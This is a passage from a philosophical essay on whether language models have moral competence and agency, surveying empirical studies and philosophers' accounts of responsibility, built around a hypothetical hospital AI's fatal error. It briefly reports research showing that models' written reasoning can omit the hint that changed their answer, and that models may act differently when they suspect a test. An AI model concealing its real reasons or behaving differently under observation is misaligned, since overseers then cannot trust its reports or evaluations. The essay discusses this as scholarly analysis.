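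Haas and her colleagues describe three obstacles to testing moral competence. The first, which they call the "facsimile problem", is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, whose importance varies with context. The third is that people all over the world use the same models but do not share one morality, so there may be no single right answer to compare a model's answer with. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue that agreement with human verdicts may not adequately measure the moral reasoning that models need in real use.

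The roadmap in the *Nature* paper calls for tests designed to expose a model's mistakes, as well as tests that look for signs of competence. One suggested case is a man who donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A thoughtful answer might discuss what it means for the child that its grandfather is also its biological father. An answer that objects to incest is based on a resemblance, since nobody in the story has sex with a relative. The case is useful because it is rare, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on many discussions of it.

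### Do stated reasons match choices?

If a model's moral reasons are only for show, they may not match its choices. Kasat and colleagues looked for this mismatch in 13 models. They gave each model six well-known dilemmas, with three kinds of instruction, and collected more than 600 answers. Another model then sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People at Stage 1 reason about avoiding punishment, people at Stage 4 about rules and social order, and people at Stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles.

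The models reasoned at Stage 5 or 6 in 86 per cent of their answers, compared with roughly 20 per cent for adults. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", because they think training has given models the vocabulary of mature reasoning without the development that normally precedes it. They also found that the models' stage hardly changed from one dilemma to the next.

This interpretation is doubtful. A moral philosopher would probably appeal to principles in all six dilemmas too, and we would not conclude that she was faking. A machine also doesn't have to develop a way of reasoning as a child does, and two answers at the same stage can differ greatly in content.

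The comparison of the models' reasons with their choices is more relevant. Kasat and colleagues measured the association between them with Cramér's V, which is 0 if two classifications are unrelated and 1 if one completely predicts the other. It was 0.61, so for most models the reasons and choices broadly agreed. In some models, the reasons fitted a higher stage than the choices did. This gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in two large models trained for reasoning.

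But Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, not their choices. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he cannot afford. One person says he should steal it because a life is worth more than property, another because his wife's family will think badly of him if he doesn't. They make the same choice but reason at different stages. So it is unclear what makes a choice a Stage 3 choice, and some of the mismatch may come from the classification.

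Kasat and colleagues also cite experiments that avoid this difficulty. In one, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints to the answer into exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. These questions were not about morality, and both models are now old, but the method shows directly that a model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer. Researchers could use the method on moral questions, for instance by hinting at the verdict the user would like to hear.

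### Do models rank values consistently?

Someone who weighs moral values against one another should be able to put them in some order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models do this. They imagine a model that must choose among three military targets. Striking A will make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B will damage an ally's tanks, and striking C will destroy a holy site. If the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no ranking can represent its judgements, however good its reason for each one sounds. The property it lacks is transitivity:

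if x is at least as wrong as y, and y is at least as wrong as z, then x is at least as wrong as z.

The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The six sets of descriptions ranged from more to less severe, and each model saw every set in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices. The researchers used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, which also showed how firm each preference was.

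In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the direction of every preference. Only eight met the stricter standard of at least 90 per cent probability for each choice. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad.

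The 36 sets are impressive because random choices rarely form a ranking. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible patterns of preference, of which only 7! = 5,040 are rankings. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a ranking about once in 400 attempts. However, a model that tends to favour whichever description comes first might also produce one, which is why the reversed order matters. Some of the 26 changes may be as small as a swap of two neighbouring principles, but Grok's reversal is larger.

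The experiment did not allow the models to reason before answering, and models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions. People are also sensitive to order, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of trolley cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. An inconsistent ranking is a fault in a moral reasoner, but it can't show that a model isn't one, since philosophers are inconsistent too.

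Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can hide the inconsistency. When they combined all the answers from each model, four of the five had a tidy ranking that placed physical harm first. For the three of these models they checked, the combined ranking matched none of the individual sets. Earlier studies that credited models with humanlike values often relied on such averages.

### The same dilemma in different words

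Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models as agents that had to act in three cases. In the first, a model monitors a factory with a chemical leak, and an engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval. In the second, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, someone opening an account asks what a financial company does with personal data, and the model can answer or just send a link. Each case had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each combination was run 100 times.

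They did not say which choice was right. They scored stability across wordings (S), whether the choice moved in only one direction as the stakes rose (M), and decisiveness, which is low if a model chooses each option about half the time (D). They then added facts that made one option better for everyone and gave the model permission to take it. If the model took this option in a share c of the trials, its score was P = 2c − 1. The overall score is

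C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4),

with P counted as zero if it is negative. The averages ran from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and no model did well in all three cases.

Most worryingly, a rewording that preserved every morally relevant fact changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points at one level of stakes. The largest such change was over 50 points for eight of the nine models. An employee would not be a good judge of leaks if they reported one when the memo said "escaping" but ignored it when the memo said "leaking."

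These are each model's worst results, though, and the researchers designed the dilemmas to be finely balanced, so a small influence could change a model's answer. The models did respond to the stakes. Claude recommended the expensive plan in 96 per cent of runs when the extra cost was trivial and in 2 per cent when it would take half the customer's pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and case, M was at least 0.9.

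A high overall score does not prove competence either. Several smaller models scored very well on the chemical leak by deferring to the engineer however dangerous the leak was. Claude scored 0.81 on the data question with D = 1 and P = 0.43, which means it chose the clearly better option in only about 72 per cent of the trials. It favoured openness so strongly that it still gave details when told that the company's documents contained errors and that the customer would prefer to read the policy online. Its consistency came partly from not taking account of changes in the situation.

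### Judging people and judging models

We also judge people by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains. DeBaets argues that decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them, and that critics like Searle demand a vague "something" that no machine could ever have. Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* defends the test as a good way to show that an artificial system can act morally.

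People's stated reasons are also not always their real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and they said they had chosen it for its quality. Similarly, a model's answer can follow a hint while its explanation gives another reason.

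So it would be unfair to demand that a model always give an accurate account of why it made a choice. But the same words are weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a model than when they come from a person. When a stranger gives wise advice about the piano, we assume that she learned about families by living in one, as people usually do. A language model has read a vast number of such answers. If a pupil has seen the exam paper in advance, we learn little from her full marks about what she understands, although she may understand all of it. Freire and colleagues warn of "linguistic pareidolia", a tendency to perceive a mind in fluent language as we see faces in clouds.

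When a model may have already seen the test questions, examiners should set new ones, as Haas and her colleagues do with their unusual cases. Each case should be paired with a similar one in which a different verdict is right, so that a model cannot succeed by always giving the cautious answer. Examiners should also reword the cases, since a model that has recognised what matters in a case should still recognise it when the wording changes. People should answer the reworded cases too, because Zhu and Lazar have shown how much a result can depend on comparing models and people on the same task. Libert and colleagues had no human comparison, so we don't know how much a careful person's answers would change with the wording.

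Other evidence could come from inside the model. Suppose researchers find a feature in a network that is active whenever a patient has refused treatment, and they switch it off. If the model now approves the operation and stops mentioning the refusal, the refusal probably helped determine both its verdict and its explanation. If it approves the operation but still cites the refusal as decisive, its explanation did not describe how it decided. Nobody can run this experiment on a surgeon, so in this respect we could learn more about a model's reasons than about a surgeon's.

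Hospitals let a surgeon operate alone only after senior colleagues have watched her work for years, including on nights when she is tired and has no reason to think anyone is assessing her. Speaking well about consent at her interview is not enough. Developers can also monitor a model's conduct, over far more cases than any surgeon will ever see. But a model may behave differently if something in its instructions suggests a test, and developers often replace a model within months, so much of their record is about a system that people no longer use.

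## Whether moral agency requires understanding

A 61-year-old man comes to a hospital's emergency department with chest pain. A nurse types in his record that the pain is "ripping" and goes through to his back, a classic warning sign of a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. His heart trace and first blood test are normal. The hospital's assistant program, which runs on a language model, processes his record and recommends sending him home, taking no account of the nurse's note. A junior doctor with eleven other patients to see follows the advice, and the man dies of a torn aorta that night.

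Stahl would deny that the program is a moral agent, because he thinks it cannot grasp what the note means. To reach this conclusion, he also has to show that a being without understanding cannot act wrongly, or cannot be answerable for what it does. His view fits how we ordinarily assign blame. If a three-year-old switches off a patient's ventilator because she likes the light on the button, nobody blames her, since she doesn't know what the machine is for. It is harder to say whether her act was wrong or only had a terrible result, and philosophers disagree about the same question for machines.

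### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend what they call "mind-less morality". They set three conditions for being an agent:

- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

An agent of this kind is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. To judge its actions, we choose something to observe and set a threshold for it. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any of them crosses it. For the hospital program, we might estimate each discharged patient's risk of dying within a week and set the threshold at one in 500. If the man's symptoms put his risk at one in five, the program crossed the threshold by discharging him, whether or not it understood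 the nurse's note.

A system counts as an agent only at a stated level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we use to describe it. The doctors see a program that reacts to new entries, rechecks records overnight without being asked, and changes its advice when someone tells it about a new hospital rule. At their level, it meets all three conditions for agency. An engineer may describe the same program by the numbers in its network, which have not changed since training ended. At her level, the program is not an agent because it is not adaptable.

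In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use this sort of difference to argue against Floridi and Sanders. The paper treats a program as controlled by a table, and compares the user's view of the program with the designer's. If the program cannot modify its table, it differs from a human agent in a way the designer can see. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They think the designer would keep a strong moral responsibility even if the program could rewrite its whole table.

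Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this, because they separate doing evil from being responsible for it. In *Moral zombies* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz explains that they call an agent accountable for an outcome if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as beliefs and purposes. Véliz rejects this separation. In her view, identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame.

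A hospital could still find the threshold useful, because it needs an alarm whenever a program crosses a safety limit and shouldn't have to settle first whether the program has a mind. But the definition is too crude to describe moral character. Under it, a doctor who sends 10,000 patients home safely and makes one dangerous mistake would be evil.

The American philosopher James Moor instead sorted machines into four grades, which Véliz summarises:

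| Moor's grade | What it takes | When the hospital program would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences. | It already does, because bad advice can kill a patient. |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers had ethics in mind, as with a cash machine. | The company made sure that it cannot discharge anyone without a doctor's approval. |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical problems and works out solutions itself. | It notices that doctors are sending people home early to free beds, and proposes a fairer way to share them. |
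| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and thoughts that are about things. | It has a mind and freely chooses its advice. |

Véliz objects that explicit and full ethical agents are the same. She thinks nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. If "adequately" means about as well as most people, the tests of moral sensitivity give some reason to doubt her claim, at least for problems described in writing. She could set a higher standard, but a program's failure to meet it would not show that the failure was caused by a lack of feeling. Moor's category of explicit ethical agents is therefore worth keeping for machines that can work through an ethical problem when nobody knows whether they have a mind.

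### Free choice, consciousness and intention

Kenneth Einar Himma, an American philosopher, says that a moral agent must know right from wrong, and he divides this knowledge into four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as that one may not deliberately harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must be able to tell which facts make a rule relevant, and it must apply the rules correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to someone.

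A moral agent must also choose freely, which means at least that it directly causes its own behaviour. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry does not freely choose to lash out. In Himma's view, a dog can act but cannot deliberate on reasons as people can.

A current language model seems to have all four abilities to a fair degree, judging by what it writes. The program failed to pick out a relevant fact when it overlooked the nurse's note, but doctors overlook notes too, and one mistake does not show that they lack the ability. Himma's case against the program therefore depends on his view that all these abilities presuppose consciousness. He argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to a being that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also quotes him as saying that the very concept of deliberation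 presupposes conscious reasoning.

One might object that blame can serve a purpose without shame. If a hospital censures a surgeon who feels no shame, the censure still warns her colleagues. Himma could reply that the surgeon is at least capable of shame, whereas censuring the program would be like scolding a faulty ventilator. This explains why blaming the program seems pointless, but not why the program couldn't know right from wrong. To show that, he needs his claim that deliberation is conscious by definition. If that claim is right, a program that weighs the same considerations without consciousness does not deliberate, but it remains unclear what the program would get wrong as a result.

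Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, puts the weight on intention. Deborah Johnson, who taught at the University of Virginia, takes five conditions for an action from the standard philosophical account:

1. The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. It does something outwardly.
3. Its internal state causes what it does.
4. What it does has an effect on the world.
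5. The effect is on someone who can be harmed or helped.

The hospital program meets the last four conditions. Changes inside the computer cause words to appear on a screen, the doctor acts on them and the man dies. Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition, above all because they have no intention to act, which she believes comes from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach, but only John forms the intention to shoot her.

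Some people reply that learning systems are not fully predictable either, so they may have a freedom of their own. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is like ours in the way that matters morally. That is a good reason for doubt, but it does not establish her further claim that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. She also admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. Many philosophers hold that human choices have causes like everything else, and that people are free if they act on their own reasons. On their view, whether a program could be free depends on whether it could have reasons of its own.

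Johnson's other argument doesn't depend on freedom. She describes a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. A boulder that fell on the child would have no such history. Johnson therefore calls computers "moral entities". People have built purposes into them, so they aren't neutral objects, but they act only together with the people who design and use them. In the hospital, for instance, somebody decided how to weigh the risk of sending a sick man home against the problems of a full ward.

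Like Stahl, Johnson holds that computers have meaning only in relation to people. An obvious objection is that children also get many of their purposes from others, and a learning program may do things its designers never specified. Johnson considers a program that learns better ways to break into other computers. She replies that it learns the way its programmers made it learn, and that people who release a program they cannot predict take a risk and should answer for it.

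She is right that the people are responsible, but their responsibility does not rule out another agent. If a father teaches his son to race on public roads and the son crashes, both are to blame. To treat the program differently from the son, we need to say what the program lacks, and it is not enough to say that people made it for their own purposes.

### Acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 article about autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser argued that even a weapon that always chose a legitimate target would lack the ability to act for the right reasons. They compared such a weapon to a soldier who fights in a just war but kills out of racial hatred.

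The hospital case can show the same thing when the outcome is good. Suppose the program had recommended keeping the man in, but only because patients with his kind of insurance usually stayed longer in the records it learned from. He would have lived, but nobody would think the program deserved credit. A doctor who kept him in because of the ripping pain would deserve some credit. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz quotes, explains the difference by saying that someone deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right.

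However, a machine without beliefs or desires acts for no reason, unlike the hateful soldier, who acts for a bad one. A patient might sensibly prefer a reliable program with no motives to a kind doctor who makes more mistakes. Purves and his co-authors could answer that decisions about life and death should rest on concern for the people affected, and that a machine can lack malice without having that concern. Patients may disagree about how much this matters, and those who choose the program need not think it deserves praise.

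Researchers can find out whether the nurse's note made a difference to the recommendation, by deleting it and running the program again. Véliz would say that this does not make the note a *reason* for the program. Her argument starts from the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and betray its friends, and would never feel sympathy or remorse. She has no trouble imagining that such a creature does harm, since hurricanes do too. She argues that it makes no sense as a moral agent, and that algorithms are in the same position:

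1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel values anything.
4. There is not enough evidence to suggest that algorithms feel.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot sees a person struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. The person's struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot does not know what aching arms feel like and has no wish to relieve them. Véliz requires an agent to have felt some kinds of pain, but not every kind.

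This is close to Stahl's view, since the zombie lacks an understanding of what it means to hurt someone. The main objection is that a machine needs nothing more to be a moral agent if it responds appropriately to moral reasons, limits the harm it does and improves when people criticise it. Véliz replies that algorithms follow instructions that only approximate morality, because such rules keep needing exceptions, much as McDowell argued. She also writes that one can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons.

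These replies apply better to older, rule-based machines than to language models. A doctor who types "but the pain goes through to his back" may well get a model to reverse its advice. Véliz could insist that the doctor's words changed the output without mattering to the model, but her argument would then depend on her claim that only a being with feelings can value anything.

She supports that claim with the Scottish philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Kant disagreed, and described a man whose own sorrows have left him with no sympathy for others but who still helps them because it is his duty. Véliz could reply that this man remembers what suffering is like. The same is true of every human example, so none of them can show whether a being that had never felt anything could care about a duty.

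She also replies that if we count algorithms as moral agents, the people who make and use them will escape blame. This is an important warning about the effects of calling machines moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they aren't. It would be a reason to avoid calling them moral agents even if they were.

### Moral reasons without consciousness

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Zacharus Gudmunsen accepts that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons but denies that it must be conscious. He sets two conditions. The agent must have the capacity to respond to moral reasons adequately, by which he means roughly as well as a typical human being, and the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions. He requires capacities because a prisoner in chains is still a moral agent, even though the prisoner may be unable to act.

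Gudmunsen thinks that an agent can respond to a moral reason without grasping it conceptually. He imagines a person who cannot speak and who acts well through sympathy, or through a refined habit of imitating others, but cannot put the reasons into words. If he is right, something that lacks conceptual understanding could still meet this condition for moral agency. The example is convincing for sympathy, which is a way of noticing what other people need. It is less convincing for imitation, because someone who only copies good people might be responding to them rather than to their reasons. Responsibility would still require some understanding, since he thinks it requires awareness of the relevant consequences of one's actions as well as control over them.

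His argument against a consciousness condition develops one that Floridi and Sanders and others had used. In their version, nobody has direct access to another being's mind, yet we decide every day who is a moral agent, so our decisions cannot depend on what is in that mind. Gudmunsen finds this too strong, because we have good evidence that other *people* are conscious. He therefore limits the argument to non-humans:

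1. We do not know whether non-humans are conscious.
2. If so, our judgements about which non-humans are moral agents cannot depend on whether they are conscious.
3. If our judgements cannot depend on it, consciousness is not a condition of moral agency for non-humans.

Himma replies that what moral agency requires is a separate question from what we can find out. Gudmunsen answers with a thought experiment about a planet like ours, where half of what people call water is H₂O, the other half is another substance, XYZ, and it is impossible to tell the two apart. The people there surely use "water" for both. It would be odd to say that half their statements about water are false because of a difference nobody could detect.

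But those people never meet a case in which they know which substance they have. We do know of conscious beings, as Gudmunsen accepts when he limits his argument to non-humans. We could therefore learn from human cases that moral agents are conscious, and still be unable to tell whether a machine qualifies. Similarly, we learn what "murderer" means from solved murders, and the word can apply to a man whose crime nobody will ever discover. Gudmunsen's argument gives us a reason to doubt that we could recognise a conscious machine, which is a problem for anyone who follows Himma or Véliz, but it does not show that consciousness is irrelevant to moral agency.

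He does not conclude that today's machines are moral agents. A program may respond to moral reasons by relying on people's moral judgements, as the hospital program does if it learned from doctors' decisions. He thinks such a program is not responsible for the result. He also argues that designed systems generally lack autonomy, and he thinks the most promising way to make an artificial moral agent is to let one evolve.

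### Who answers for the death

None of these philosophers discusses the hospital program, but their conditions imply the following verdicts if we assume that it has no conscious experience:

| Account | Did the program do wrong? | Can we blame it? | Who must answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, if it counts as an agent at the chosen level and crossed the threshold | No | People with the relevant intentions |
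| Moor | It did harm, and if it is an explicit ethical agent it also made an ethical mistake | No, since it is not a full ethical agent | The people behind it |
| Himma | No, because moral standards do not apply to it | No | Those who chose freely and knew right from wrong |
| Johnson | Not by itself, but it was part of what people did | No | Its designers and users |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | No, because it acted for no reason, good or bad | No | Those who let it decide |
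| Véliz | No, it only caused harm | No | Those who designed, commissioned, installed and audited it |
| Gudmunsen | No, though a future machine could | No | The people whose judgements it relies on, and those who use it |

Stahl's inference from a lack of understanding to a lack of moral agency is therefore fairly safe if a moral agent must be answerable, though these philosophers give different reasons for it. The inference fails if a moral agent need only be a source of good or evil, as Floridi and Sanders propose. Whether philosophers discover or choose these conditions for moral agency is a separate question.

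Being a moral agent is also different from being responsible for a particular event. The junior doctor is a moral agent, but she would not be to blame if someone had deleted the nurse's note before she saw the record. People sometimes have to answer for harm that was not their fault, as when parents pay for a window their small child broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties moral responsibility to voluntary actions whose outcomes make praise or blame appropriate, but compensation can be due even when neither is appropriate.

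Everyone involved in the man's death may have an excuse. The doctor can say that the program had usually been right and that she had no time to check. The hospital can point to the company's safety tests, and the company can point to its instruction that a doctor must review every recommendation. The engineers can say that none of them wrote a rule about nurses' notes. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), calls this difficulty the "responsibility gap". The program cannot be accountable, but it is hard to make a clear case against any one person or to divide the blame.

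The size of the gap depends on the facts. If the company knew from its tests that the program sometimes overlooked nurses' notes and told nobody, there is hardly any gap. If the hospital left one doctor with twelve patients to save money, its managers bear some responsibility whatever the program recommended. There is a real gap only if everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

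### Quasi-responsibility

In 2006, Stahl proposed holding a computer quasi-responsible when this has good effects for society. His proposal does not depend on whether the computer is an agent or a person, so it does not depend on his claim about meaning either. It is unclear whether he would still make that claim about language models.

He suggests that the usual conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge, freedom and emotions, matter because they allow responsibility to serve its social purpose. The threat of punishment deters a doctor because she can foresee it, fears it and can change what she does. A computer has no fear, so the threat cannot deter it in this way, but he thinks holding it responsible may still be useful.

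Stahl sees that we can't infer that computers *are* responsible from the fact that it would be useful if they were. He therefore writes of "quasi-responsibility", following the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who described nations as quasi-agents. He also argues that computers make decisions in a sense good enough for this purpose. A red light and a policeman can both stop a driver, and the effect is the same whatever goes on inside them.

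An inquiry into the man's death could hold the program quasi-responsible. The inquiry could suspend the program in every hospital and pay the family from a fund for harm the program causes, before anyone decides how much the doctor, the hospital and the company are to blame.

But these measures deter the people who make, sell and use the program, not the program itself, and the law can often hold those people liable directly. It could make the company pay for any harm its product does, without proof that the company was careless. The tribunal that ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger did not have to hold the chatbot quasi-responsible first. Stahl's proposal would be most useful where there are too many contributors to single one out, though somebody would still have to decide who pays into the fund.

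Someone also has to decide what counts as "the program". Stahl asks whether the subject of quasi-responsibility is the hardware, the software or a combination, and leaves the question open. It is harder to answer now because the hospital may have written the instructions, one company may have built the assistant and another may have trained the underlying model. If the fault is in the model, banning the assistant leaves the same fault in every other product that uses that model.

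The most serious worry is that people will use the program as a scapegoat. Véliz fears that if algorithms become empty targets of blame, we will stop seeing the people behind them as responsible. Johnson thinks that treating computers as independent agents encourages the belief that technology develops by itself, which discourages people from demanding better designs. Both warnings are about moral agency, but they also apply to quasi-responsibility. A hospital spokesman could say the program made an error and the hospital has withdrawn it, and the public might never ask about the company's tests or the twelve patients.

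Stahl answers that quasi-responsibility should lead to more findings about people. He calls for institutions that can hold designers, programmers, managers and users to account. That is the right aim, but calling the program quasi-responsible does nothing to achieve it. The inquiry would need a further rule, for example that investigators who make a finding against a program can't close the case until they have also reported who chose the program, who tested it and who could have stopped it.

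## Whether the claims are empirical or conceptual

Stahl's claim that computers do not capture the meaning of information could be an empirical claim, which observation could refute, or a conceptual claim about what understanding requires, which observation alone could not refute. Suppose researchers tested whether the hospital's program understood the nurse's note, and it passed every test. Someone might still say that the program understands nothing, because it has never lived among people who fall ill. More tests would not settle that disagreement.

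Stahl's paper supports both an empirical and a conceptual interpretation of his claims. He calls it "basically an empirical question" whether a computer could pass the Moral Turing Test, and says his negative answer "refers to the current state of computing". He adopts the test because people's views on machines as moral subjects often depend on their metaphysical convictions, and he thinks research on behaviour could move the debate forward.

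But he also calls the life-world "the necessarily shared resource that allows communication". He infers from Wittgenstein's idea of meaning as use that a computer would have to take part in a language to understand it. He cites no experiment for this, and it is hard to see what experiment would be relevant.

His remarks about the test also conflict. He says one can define it as the criterion of moral agency, so a computer that passed would be a moral agent by that standard. But he ends by saying it would take "another debate" to work out what passing meant for the computer's moral status. If passing would leave that question open, the test is a weak criterion.

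### Four ways to read the claim

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet, but a computer called Deep Thought beat him in 1989. Stahl's claim may be a similar prediction, that computers will go on making mistakes about moral matters that people don't make. If so, it could be true for a time and false later.

A conceptual claim, by contrast, is about what a concept requires. For example, a genuine banknote is one that the central bank issued, so a forgery is still a forgery even if no shopkeeper can detect it. The definition does not imply that shops will refuse the forged note. If Stahl's claim is conceptual, it means that a machine without a life shared with others does not understand, however well it talks.

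Some claims seem to be necessary even though people had to discover them. Philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true because of what its words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that people have sometimes used "analytic truth" and "necessary truth" interchangeably, and have usually thought that empirical truths could have been otherwise. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that "water is H₂O" is a counterexample. Nobody could have learned that water is H₂O by reflecting on the word "water". But they held that, given that water is H₂O, a liquid with a different composition would not be water, even if it looked and tasted the same. Perhaps research on human beings could show in a similar way what understanding is.

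Searle assumes as "an empirical fact" that processes in the brain produce intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. From this he infers that anything else that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He calls this consequence trivial, and it is, because "equal" need only mean sufficient for the same result. An engine can pull a cart as hard as a horse does without having legs. Searle therefore allows that a machine other than a brain could think, if it had equivalent powers. He compares asking which materials have these powers to asking whether a substance unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

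Searle's claim that no program is enough for a mind is conceptual rather than empirical. According to *Searle*, a set of lecture notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, he takes it as a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for meaning, because the same system of symbols allows endlessly many interpretations. For example, the ones and zeros in a consent record could equally represent which lights are on.

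Even a successful investigation of understanding might find that the word covers more than one thing. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that "jade" covered two different minerals, and people went on calling both of them jade. Human and machine understanding might likewise turn out to be different things that share a name. Everyone who we know understands promises has had a brain, a body and some kind of upbringing, so we cannot learn from human cases alone which of these is essential.

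Finally, the matter may call for a decision about how to use a word. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, argued that whether a robot is conscious could be a question of this sort. His argument begins with Oscar, an imaginary robot that obeys the same psychological laws as a human being:

1. Robots like Oscar build robots of their own, and a robot philosopher asks whether these new robots are conscious.
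2. The philosopher knows how the new robots work, both physically and psychologically. Putnam sees no reason to think that any further fact is hidden from it.
3. The philosopher's community must therefore decide whether to treat the new robots as fellow speakers or as machines. Until it does, the statement that they are conscious is neither true nor false.
4. We are in the same position towards Oscar.

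Putnam preferred to call Oscar conscious. He thought discriminating against a robot because its parts are hard was as silly as discriminating against people because of their skin colour.

The argument is hard to accept for pain. If Oscar's hand is in a fire, it seems that it either hurts or doesn't, whatever we decide. The argument is more plausible for a status, such as being someone whose promises we accept. The argument also concerns robots with human psychology. Nobody has shown that language models have that, so there may be much to learn about them before anyone needs to decide.

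Rogers Albritton, who commented on Putnam's paper, thought Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote". He conceded that if such a robot talked to us incessantly, we might "helplessly" accept it as one of us, though that would hardly be a decision.

Word use can also shift without anyone choosing it. Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Freire and colleagues use the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" to show how an ordinary verb can make a program seem like an intentional speaker. But people also say that the sun rises, so the way people commonly speak about a thing is weak evidence of what it is.

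### Can we separate the empirical from the conceptual?

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that anyone could separate statements that are true because of their meaning from statements that are true because of the facts. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) points out that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, but also if "killed" meant "begat". Truth therefore depends on both language and the world. But Quine thought it made no sense to divide a single statement's truth into a part from each, or to say that for some statements the world's part is zero.

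In his view, observation tests our beliefs as a group. If an observation conflicts with the group, we can choose which belief to give up. We can keep any statement if we change enough of the others, and none is immune to revision. He noted that people had even proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the logical law that either a statement or its denial is true.

Stahl's argument shows what he had in mind. These four statements cannot all be true:

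- A computer can pass a test of moral conversation only if it understands the conversation.
- Nothing understands such a conversation without a body, emotions and a life shared with others.
- Current language models lack these things.
- A current language model can pass a short test of this kind.

The results since 2024 make the last statement likely, but we cannot tell from them which of the others to reject. People who think of understanding as a skill will reject the claim that it requires a body and a shared life. Searle would reject the claim that passing requires understanding. A third group might say that a model trained on people's conversations shares their life in its own way.

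Quine still allowed for differences of degree. We would readily give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street if we went there and saw none, but we would give up a law of logic only reluctantly. In 1956 the British philosophers Paul Grice and Peter Strawson defended the distinction with an example. We wouldn't believe a man who told us that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, but we wouldn't know what he meant if he told us that the three-year-old is an adult.

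Empirical and conceptual claims may differ only in degree, but that difference is enough to assess Stahl's argument. For each premise, we can ask whether a defender would revise it because of something a machine did, or would sooner say that the machine's behaviour proved nothing.

### The five premises

| Premise | Reading that fits best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acting morally requires information. | Conceptual. We don't call a sleepwalker's kick right or wrong. | A case in which someone acts rightly or wrongly with no grasp of the facts, the norms or the likely outcomes. |
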